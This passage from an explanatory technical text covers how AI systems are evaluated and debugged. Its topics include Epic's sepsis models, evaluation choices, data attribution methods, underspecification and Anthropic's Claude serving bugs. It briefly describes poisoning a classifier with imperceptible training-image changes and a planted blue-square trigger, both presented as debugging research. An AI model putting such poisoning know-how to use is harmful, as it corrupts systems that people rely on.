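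The scoring method may also have contributed, because the researchers gave each stay its highest score before the cut-off. A patient with sepsis might have only a few hours of scores before the first order, while a patient without it might have several days of scores and so more chances of a high one. This would lower the AUROC of both models and could help explain why Epic's fell below 0.5, the level of random ranking. None of this makes the model useful as an early warning, since it flagged only a fifth of sepsis cases before doctors acted.

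### Epic's revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers the following year. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company said it had adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that didn't exist when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and failing organs. Epic also replaced a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, with a large set of decision trees, and let hospitals train the model on their own patients. Because Epic made all three changes together, better results would not show which one had helped.

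Wong and colleagues tested this version in 2026 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each adapted it to their own records. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis applies to their 60% alert threshold.

| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before doctors acted | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 30% |
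| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 20% |

Leaving out the predictions made after doctors acted lowered the new model's AUROC by at most 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the old model in the earlier study. The old model also ran silently on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model did better at every site, so easier patients cannot account for the improvement.

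Excluding some sepsis cases makes the results look better than a hospital would see in practice. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only 42% of all sepsis cases.

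The sepsis label is also incomplete, because the study counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If they overlooked a patient's sepsis completely, the patient is labeled as not having it. A correct alert then counts as a false alarm, even though these patients most needed a warning.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) shows how much the definition matters. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing its scores to doctors. Across 198,494 visits, the same scores had an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

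Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test of predictions made before doctors acted. Under Sepsis-3, AUROC did not fall when they used only predictions made before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only those made before the first lactate order. They conclude that the new model does not depend on doctors' suspicions as the old one did. The lactate result weakens that conclusion, but a measure of the model's precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed.

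### How the evaluation window changes the verdict

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) measured how much a sepsis model's measured performance depends on the way its predictions are evaluated. The researchers trained a neural network on US intensive care records to estimate, every hour, the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. They then applied it to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin and evaluated its predictions in three ways.

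Continuous evaluation compares every hourly score with whether sepsis followed within six hours, and it gave an AUROC of 0.67. Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one score per patient, taken six hours before onset, and gave 0.61. Peak-score evaluation uses each patient's highest score and gave a result close to that of continuous evaluation.

Patients without sepsis have no onset time, so testers must also decide where to end these patients' records. The researchers first used the whole stay, up to seven days. They then tried onset matching, which cuts each record at the hour when a randomly chosen sepsis patient developed sepsis. Matching raised the peak-score AUROC in Berlin by 0.08, to roughly 0.75, and barely changed the other two. The same network on the same stays could thus score anywhere from 0.61 to about 0.75.

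The choice of evaluation method also changed which model performed better. The network beat a simple logistic regression in every comparison except the fixed-horizon test in Berlin without matching, so a hospital that ran only that test would have chosen the logistic regression.

Peak scores are sensitive to length of stay because each extra score is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each score has an independent 2% chance of falsely crossing the threshold. A patient with 10 scores then has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and a patient with 100 scores has an 87% chance. In Berlin, patients without sepsis tended to have longer records, which made the network look worse.

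Evaluation can also be biased in a model's favor. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version of Epic's model silently, without local training, in 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. For patients with sepsis, the per-patient test used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. This test gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Testing hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

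Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. With an eight-hour silence after each alert, AUROC fell to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alarm can silence the alert that would have come just before the patient fell ill.

Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC of 0.62 is far below the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found when they also scored individual predictions over eight hours. Local training may explain some of the gap, and so may the way the AUROC was calculated. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged the results. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival, so pooling all hours raises a model's AUROC if it gives new arrivals higher scores than patients on their third day. Comparing patients at the same hour removes that advantage.

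The length of the warning also affects the score. In the US records used in the Berlin study, the network's continuous AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.87 when the window shrank from six hours to one. Shorter windows generally gave higher scores, but an hour's notice leaves staff less time to act. Before comparing two published AUROCs, a hospital has to check the window, the unit of scoring and how each evaluation handled patients without sepsis.

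### When a warning changes the outcome

Once staff act on alerts, the predictions can change the outcomes used to judge them. Take 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. What the records later show depends on what staff do:

| Response to the alerts | Sepsis among flagged patients | Sepsis among the others | Flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
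|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore them | 80 | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Treatment prevents half the cases | 40 | 20 | 20% | 67% |
| Treatment prevents every case | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Extra orders add 24 false labels | 104 | 20 | 52% | 84% |

In the third row, the system prevented 80 cases of sepsis, but a tester who knew only the records would conclude that all 200 alerts were wrong. A model retrained on such records would learn that patients like these rarely develop sepsis and stop flagging them, so staff would no longer treat them early.

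The last row shows the opposite error. An alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than sepsis. Those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the false alarm is counted as a success. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, because doctors at all four systems were seeing the new model's alerts. They note that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and that an older model had already been issuing alerts. Both facts are reassuring, but rates can also stay stable because two effects cancel out. If treatment prevented 40 of the 80 cases and extra orders added 40 false labels, the records would look the same as in the first row.

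The simplest remedy is to run the model silently before launch, as the Mass General Brigham and Boston researchers did. Patients get no benefit during the test, and the results become less relevant as treatment and the mix of patients change. Hospitals that already rely on alerts may also be unwilling to turn them off. Wong and colleagues, for example, would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on them for care.

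A hospital could instead withhold a random share of alerts. In the example where treatment prevents half the cases, about 40% of patients with withheld alerts would develop sepsis, compared with 20% of those whose alerts staff saw. The first figure measures the model's accuracy, and the difference measures the benefit of acting on its alerts. But withholding only 20 alerts would give the 40% figure a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would require withholding about 370 alerts, and about 74 of those patients would develop sepsis that treatment could have prevented. Few ethics committees would accept that for a treatment known to work, though they might if nobody knew whether the alerts helped.

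Causal adjustment doesn't require withholding anything, because it estimates what would have happened without treatment from the flagged patients whom staff chose not to treat. Suppose 100 of the 200 flagged patients look severely ill and have a 60% risk of sepsis if untreated, while the other 100 look mildly ill and have a 20% risk. Staff treat 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. Among the 100 untreated patients, 12 severe and 16 mild ones develop sepsis. That rate of 28% underestimates the risk for all flagged patients, because most of the untreated patients were mildly ill. Staff left one in five severe patients untreated, so each untreated severe patient should count five times. They left four in five mild patients untreated, so each of those should count 1.25 times. The weighted total is 12 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 80 cases among 200 patients, which is the correct 40%.

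The calculation works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the risk. If doctors also treated patients because they looked grey, and nobody recorded that, the estimate would still be too low. The calculation also fails if staff treat every severe patient, because there are then no untreated severe patients from whom to estimate the risk without treatment.

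Hospitals can also measure directly whether care improves. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, in Healthcare IT News, reports her claim that MetroHealth's emergency department gave sepsis patients antibiotics almost an hour faster with the model, and that they lived longer. A model with an unimpressive AUROC might still achieve this if its alerts reached the right patients at the right time. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) evaluated a children's model that predicted less well than its vendor had reported. After alerts began, the average time to antibiotics still fell from 112 to 102 minutes, and patients received fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 sepsis patients to 52 of 1,114, a difference that could easily be chance. The study compared two periods, so other changes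 in the hospitals may explain some of the improvement.

### Faulty tests for language models

Tests for language models can have wrong labels too. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests accept or reject it. OpenAI had human reviewers screen the problems in 2024. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Correct fixes could fail because some tests required an implementation detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features nobody had requested.

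The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI had picked ones that a model found hard. But 59.4% of the 138 it picked is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The best models at the time were solving about 81%, so many of their remaining failures may have been due to faults in the tests.

The audit also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, which suggests that they had seen them in training. Because faulty tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it, a score of 81% could be too low or too high as a measure of programming ability. Rewriting the faulty tests would not have removed the answers from the models' training data. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one.

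### Forecast and observed performance

One direct way to check an evaluation is to compare its forecast with what happened in use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent studies to do this for five of Epic's tools.

| Tool predicts | AUROC from Epic | AUROC in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
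| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

All five fell short of Epic's figures, though two came close. If the evaluations had been equally likely to err in either direction, all five would fall short about 3% of the time. But some of the comparisons are unfair to Epic. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool covered only cancer patients, who are probably harder to rank because so many are seriously ill. The third covered more than 215,000 older adults and found an AUROC of 0.82. The pooled figures also hide large differences between hospitals. In one study, the first sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, so no single figure could have been accurate for all nine.

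In *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies tested first-generation models, and pointed to the validation of its new sepsis model at four health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 for the second version, and that forecast held up in the validation, where the four systems found 0.82 to 0.92. Local training probably helped, because it made the patients behind the forecast more like the patients the model was used on.

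Developers of language models often need to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations will find no failures about 90% of the time, yet a million conversations after release will include about ten. A test of that size that finds no failures rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million conversations.

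In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast harmful behaviour that is too rare to show up in a small test. For each test question, they estimated the probability, however small, that the model would give a harmful answer. The highest probabilities in a sample rise in a regular way as the sample grows, so the researchers could extrapolate from a small test to far more questions. They predicted when several kinds of harmful behaviour would emerge in sets up to 1,000 times larger. They checked these forecasts against larger collections of test questions, not against failures among real users. Forecasting failures in actual use also requires assuming that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers, but people trying to make a model misbehave will look for questions that the testers missed.

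## Tracing an error to training examples and parts of the model

Comparing datasets, labels and tests can explain why a system does badly over many cases. To explain a single wrong output, a developer can ask whether it would have been different without a particular training example, or if a particular part of the trained model were disabled. These are counterfactual questions, meaning questions about what would happen if one thing changed and the rest stayed the same.

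Ablation, which means disabling part of the model to see what changes, takes little computation because the developer only has to run the model again. Removing a training example takes far more, because the developer has to retrain the model. Doing that separately for each of a million examples would take a million training runs, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result.

### Estimating the effect of one training example

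Statisticians began using influence functions in the 1970s to find out how much a fitted model depends on each data point. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. The method works out how the model would respond if training gave one example very slightly less weight, then scales that response up to full removal. If z is one of n training examples and t is a test case, removing z changes the loss on t by approximately

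(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how strongly the training example z pulls on the model's parameters. It is small when the model already fits z well. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves, and so how firmly the other examples hold the parameters in place. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives the distance the parameters would move, and ∇L(t) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test case t. A negative result means that the model would do better on t without z.

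Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts that every patient will stay in hospital for θ days. The loss is half the squared error. The 100 training stays average 5 days, so θ = 5. One of these stays lasted 25 days. A new patient stays for 4 days, so the loss is ½ × 1² = 0.5. The gradient is 5 − 4 = 1 for the new patient and 5 − 25 = −20 for the long stay, and H is 1. The estimated effect of removing the long stay on the new patient's loss is (1/100) × 1 × 1 × (−20) = −0.20. Retraining on the other 99 stays gives θ = 4.80 and a loss of 0.32, so the true effect is −0.18.

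The matrix H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Koh and Liang approximated the calculation without writing H out, then checked the approximation by removing images of handwritten digits from the training data. For a network with 2,616 parameters, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 across the 100 most influential images. After each removal, they continued training from the existing parameters, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

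Computing influences can be much faster than retraining. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) reports computing every influence in five training sets of 6,810 examples in 75 seconds, whereas retraining without each example in turn would have taken about 24 hours. That model's output layer was simple enough for an exact calculation. In general, the formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, but neural networks usually violate this assumption, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*.

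*Datamodels* (2022) describes a more direct approach. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on one test case, and fit the equation

output ≈ b + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the subset includes example i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ estimates the effect of including example i. On a collection of small photographs, the fitted equations predicted the average output of networks trained on new subsets almost perfectly. But someone has to train all those models first, and *DsDm* (2024) describes this step as the reason the method is expensive.

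*TRAK* (2023) avoids most of that training by treating a trained network's output as a linear function of its parameters. It also compresses each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, which makes the equivalent of H small enough to invert. Its accuracy depends on how good the linear approximation is.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers usually test these methods by removing random sets of training examples, retraining the model, and comparing the predicted outputs with the actual ones. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method correctly ranks the retrained models by their output and about 0 if it does no better than guessing.

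In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) came close to a perfect score by calculating the influence function exactly, working backwards through every step of training. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) aimed for speed by compressing the stored gradients further than TRAK-type methods do. They compared their method with EK-FAC, a more faithful but slower approximation of the influence function.

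| Model | Method | Correlation with retraining | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | MAGIC | 0.96 | 3 to 5 training runs per test case |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | MAGIC | 0.97 | 3 to 5 training runs per test case |
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours for 487 test cases |
| GPT-2 small | LoRIF | 0.34 | 287 seconds for 487 test cases |

The MAGIC figures are for removing 1% of the data. Older methods scored 0.25 on the same image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC becomes less accurate when 20% of the data is removed, because the influence function extrapolates from a tiny change. It also needs a separate calculation for each test case, so it is better suited to explaining one serious error than a thousand errors. LoRIF's time of 287 seconds does not count preparation, which includes storing 511 gigabytes of compressed gradients.

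A correlation over random sets doesn't guarantee that a method can identify the effect of one example. Li and colleagues tested this on a small task with 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 of them one at a time, repeated the training with 50 random seeds, and found a correlation of 0.40 between LoRIF's estimates and the measured effects. Such estimates are useful for choosing which examples to read first, but a developer who relied on their exact ranking would often be wrong.

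Evidence is more limited for larger models. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Repeated retraining was infeasible at that size, so they checked whether one more training step on the highest-ranked examples made the model's answer more likely. That shows the examples can push the model towards the answer, but the model might have learned it without them. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) did retrain from scratch, but for only four test passages.

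Planted errors offer a clearer test, because the researchers know which examples caused them. *DATE-LM* (2025) altered facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. The model repeated the errors less often when it was retrained without the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter language model invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. They then measured what share of the documents stating a fact each attribution method ranked at the top. When one document stated each fact, TRAK found about 90% of them and EK-FAC 70%. When 50 documents stated each fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. A simple search for matching words did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

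Part of the problem was that the methods averaged over every word in a document, though only a few words stated the fact. The usual loss made this worse because its gradient is only 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the correct next word. A word that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore counts a hundredth as much as it would with log-odds, even if it states the fact. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and kept only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

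Repeated facts cause another difficulty that better scoring can't remove. If 50 documents contain the same false statement, deleting one leaves 49, and the model will probably still repeat it. An estimate of zero influence for each document would then be correct, even though the 50 together caused the error. The developer has to test removing them as a group.

### Attributing an output to parts of the model

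Two parts of a model can also each be enough to produce the same error. Ablating only one leaves the error in place, so a developer who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces COAR, a method that ablates many parts of a model at once. One image classifier they studied had 22,720 filters, which are small groups of parameters that respond to visual patterns. They set a random 5% of the filters to zero, recorded the margin for one image, and repeated this 100,000 times. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. They then fitted an equation like a datamodel, with sᵢ now showing whether filter i was working. A filter with a negative weight lowers the margin, so ablating it should raise the margin.

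COAR's predictions for new random ablations had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured margins, compared with 0.34 for adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone. COAR still underestimates the effect of filters that can substitute for each other. Each run turns off 5% of the filters, so two particular filters are off together in about 250 of the 100,000 runs. Ablating one changes the margin only when the other is also off, which happens about 5% of the time, so the equation assigns each filter about 5% of their joint effect.

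Shah and colleagues then used the weights to correct errors. The classifier had labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and ablating three filters corrected the label. The average margin on other images barely changed, although the images most affected also contained pen-like objects. They could correct every misclassified image in the validation set this way, with a separate edit for each, and the median loss of overall accuracy was at most 0.2%. On a set of 50,000 images, a loss of 0.2 percentage points means about 100 more errors in exchange for one correction.

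An edit is more worthwhile if it corrects a whole class of errors. For example, a classifier of celebrity photographs was only 47% accurate on the group of people it handled worst. Ablating 26 filters raised that accuracy to 85% but lowered overall accuracy by 5%.

Language model researchers often use a related technique, activation patching, which replaces one of the model's internal values (activations) while it processes a text. For example, they could save an activation while the model completes "The capital of France is" and insert it while the model completes "The capital of Germany is". If the answer changes to Paris, that activation carries information about the country. Shah and colleagues compare patching to ablating one part at a time, so it can miss backups in the same way.

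COAR also predicted the effects of ablation in two language models, GPT-2 completing simple stories and Phi-2 answering yes-or-no questions. But all five editing experiments used models that classify images. These experiments are good evidence that ablation can correct an image classifier, and much weaker evidence that it would correct a chatbot's false statement without harming its other answers.

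### When the same training produces different models

Sometimes an error depends on chance events during training, and there may be no faulty training example or part of the model to find. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but may behave differently elsewhere.

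Forecasting an epidemic is a simple case. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they remain infectious. This rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so the two versions fit the early case counts equally well. Yet at the peak of the epidemic, the first version has 30% of the population infected at once and the second has 4.5%. Measuring how long patients remain infectious would help to choose between them, while more early case counts would hardly help.

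D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, which determines a network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which classifiers would do better on the pixelated ones.

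Underspecification explains the spread between the classifiers, but not most of the 56-point fall in average accuracy, which all of them shared. A developer who retrained with new seeds and chose the best of the 50 would still have a classifier that failed on most pixelated images.

The random seed mattered more in a test of BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions with different seeds to judge how similar two sentences are. Each version's scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then had each version rate how similar a sentence about, say, a doctor was to the same sentence about a man and to the same sentence about a woman. The correlation between the difference in these two ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Some versions therefore relied on gender much more than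 others, although their scores on the standard test were nearly the same.

Medical models can vary in the same way. In one comparison, two models for detecting eye disease caused by diabetes differed only in their random seed. They were about equally well calibrated on images from the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration clearly differed on images from a fifth type.

Developers can look for underspecification by retraining with several seeds and rerunning the failed cases on each model. If every model fails in the same way, the cause is probably something they share, such as the data or the objective. If only some fail, the developers wrongly assumed that models with the same test scores would behave the same way in use. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, recommend writing down the behaviour a system needs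 and testing for it directly. For the eye models, that would mean testing on images from the cameras that clinics will use.

Random variation also limits what anyone can attribute to the training data. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected squared error of an estimate into two terms:

(estimate − average output)² + variance of the output between training runs.

A better attribution method can reduce its own estimation error, but not the variation between training runs. Suppose changing the seed alone gives the loss on a test case a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an example raises the loss by 0.02. The difference between one run with the example and one without it has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which hides the effect. With independent seeds, it would take about 200 such pairs to make the effect twice its standard error. MAGIC avoids this problem by keeping the seed fixed,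 so it estimates the effect of removing the example on one particular model. That estimate may not hold for the next model the developers train.

### Influence and blame

Even a perfect estimate of influence doesn't show that an example is faulty. In the hospital example, removing the 25-day stay improves the prediction for the new patient by the same amount whether the record is accurate or someone mistyped 2.5 as 25. The developer should correct a typing error, but deleting an accurate record makes the model slightly worse for other patients who stay a long time.

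Koh and Liang showed with real hospital records that the training examples with the most influence on an error can all be correct. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

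The scores correctly singled out the children, which the model's weights had not done, because 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the one for being a child. But all four children's records were accurate. The error arose because the other 20 children were missing from the training data, and an influence function can only score examples that are in that data. Deleting the records of the three children who had returned would have left the model with only one child to learn from.

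Influence is more reliable for choosing which training examples to inspect. Koh and Liang also reversed the labels of 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter. Checking emails in order of influence found the wrong labels sooner than checking them at random or starting with those the model fitted worst. But inspection doesn't always reveal the problem. In another experiment, they targeted test images one at a time. For each, they altered one of the 1,800 training images too slightly for a person to notice and kept its correct label. This reversed the model's answer on 57% of the targeted images.

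Influential text may not contain the claim the developer is investigating. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. They then looked at the ten most influential sentences for each fact that a model trained on Wikipedia had learned from such sentences. Of these, 19% mentioned both names in the fact and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments, such as a place and a date, which the researchers attribute to a scoring step that favours very short texts. They warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame" for the people who supplied the data.

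Removing the supporting sentences lowered the model's accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some sentences, but a model can also guess an answer from indirect evidence, so deleting every document that states a falsehood might not stop a model from repeating it.

Ablation can also mislead developers about which part of a model caused an error. Setting a part to zero gives later parts inputs that they may never have received in training, and this alone can change the output. Developers can check for this by ablating the part in another way, such as adding random noise to its parameters. A part may also only pass on an error from elsewhere. Suppose one part of a language model extracts the wrong date from a document and a later part copies it into the answer. Ablating either part removes the wrong date. If the developer instead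 gives the later part the correct date and the answer comes out right, the error arose before the later part.

A model's error may originate in its training data rather than its design. Shah and colleagues added a blue square to half of the aeroplane pictures in a training set, and the classifier learned to treat the square as a sign of an aeroplane. Adding the square to test pictures cut its accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 filters raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by no more than one point. The error depended on those filters, but it came from the altered training pictures, so a new model trained on the same pictures would probably learn it again.

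## Faults in the software, agents and people around the model

Software sits between the users of an AI system and its trained network. It chooses a server, assembles the text the network reads, turns the network's probabilities into words, and may let the network run tools or hand work to other agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that builds the model's context, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. A fault at any of these steps can cause wrong outputs even if the trained parameters are exactly what the developers intended.

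| Layer | What it does | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sends each request to a server | Short requests go to servers set up for very long ones |
| Numerical code | Does the network's arithmetic on a particular chip | Two operations round the same number differently |
| Sampling | Picks the next word from the probabilities | The most probable word drops out |
| Context handling | Decides which earlier text the model sees | The software deletes the model's earlier reasoning |
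| Prompt | Gives standing instructions | A limit on length makes the answers worse |
| Tools | Search the web, run code or change files | A search returns an outdated page |
| Other agents | Plan, carry out or check part of a task | A checking agent approves an invented figure |
| Human helpers | Approve actions or answer the system's questions | A remote assistant gives a Waymo car a wrong answer |

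### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that answers from Claude, Anthropic's model, had got worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the software that serves the model.

The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the software distributed work sent more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

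Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. If the software had chosen a server independently for each request, an error rate of 0.8% would have affected about a third of 50-request conversations at least once. If it had always used the first server, 0.8% of conversations would have been affected throughout and the rest not at all. Stickiness helps explain why some users reported serious problems while others noticed nothing.

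The second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that rarely fit, so an answer to an English question might contain Thai characters. The third, introduced a day later, made the software drop the most probable next word. All three were active until 2 September, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Anthropic says the reports "didn't point to any single cause".

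### How a workaround hid a compiler bug

The third bug had a longer history. Claude writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks at random from the most probable ones, whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.99. In December 2024, engineers found that on Google's TPU chips, the software sometimes dropped the most probable token even when it was set to choose that token every time. They added a workaround for this case.

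In August 2025, they traced the problem to rounding. The network computed its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which turns code into chip instructions, had moved some operations to a more precise 32-bit format to save time. Near 0.4, the 16-bit format has steps of about 0.002, so probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4003 round to the same value in that format but stay different in the 32-bit one. Operations using different formats could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could disappear.

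On 26 August, the engineers deployed new sampling code that fixed the rounding problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but a compiler bug made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

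Fixing a real fault had therefore made Claude's answers worse. An engineer who judged the rounding diagnosis only by what happened next would have wrongly rejected it. The workaround's success had also been misleading, because it stopped the symptom without removing every cause.

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers isolated it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors, which suggested that the fault was in the TPU software rather than the trained model. They then switched to an exact search. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that fitted it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

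Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Rare faults also have little effect on an average score. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests and spoils half of those answers, accuracy falls by at most 0.4 percentage points, while chance alone moves a score of 80% on 1,000 questions by about 1.3 points. If the same bug affected 16% of requests, accuracy could fall by 8 points, but a test would show this only if its questions went through the affected servers. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the answers that users were complaining about. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

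### Staggered changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes them to three changes:

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
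| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first was deliberate. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Medium effort was only slightly less capable in Anthropic's tests. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default.

The second change was meant to make resuming a session after an hour's break cheaper by clearing old reasoning once. Because of a coding error, the software cleared it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

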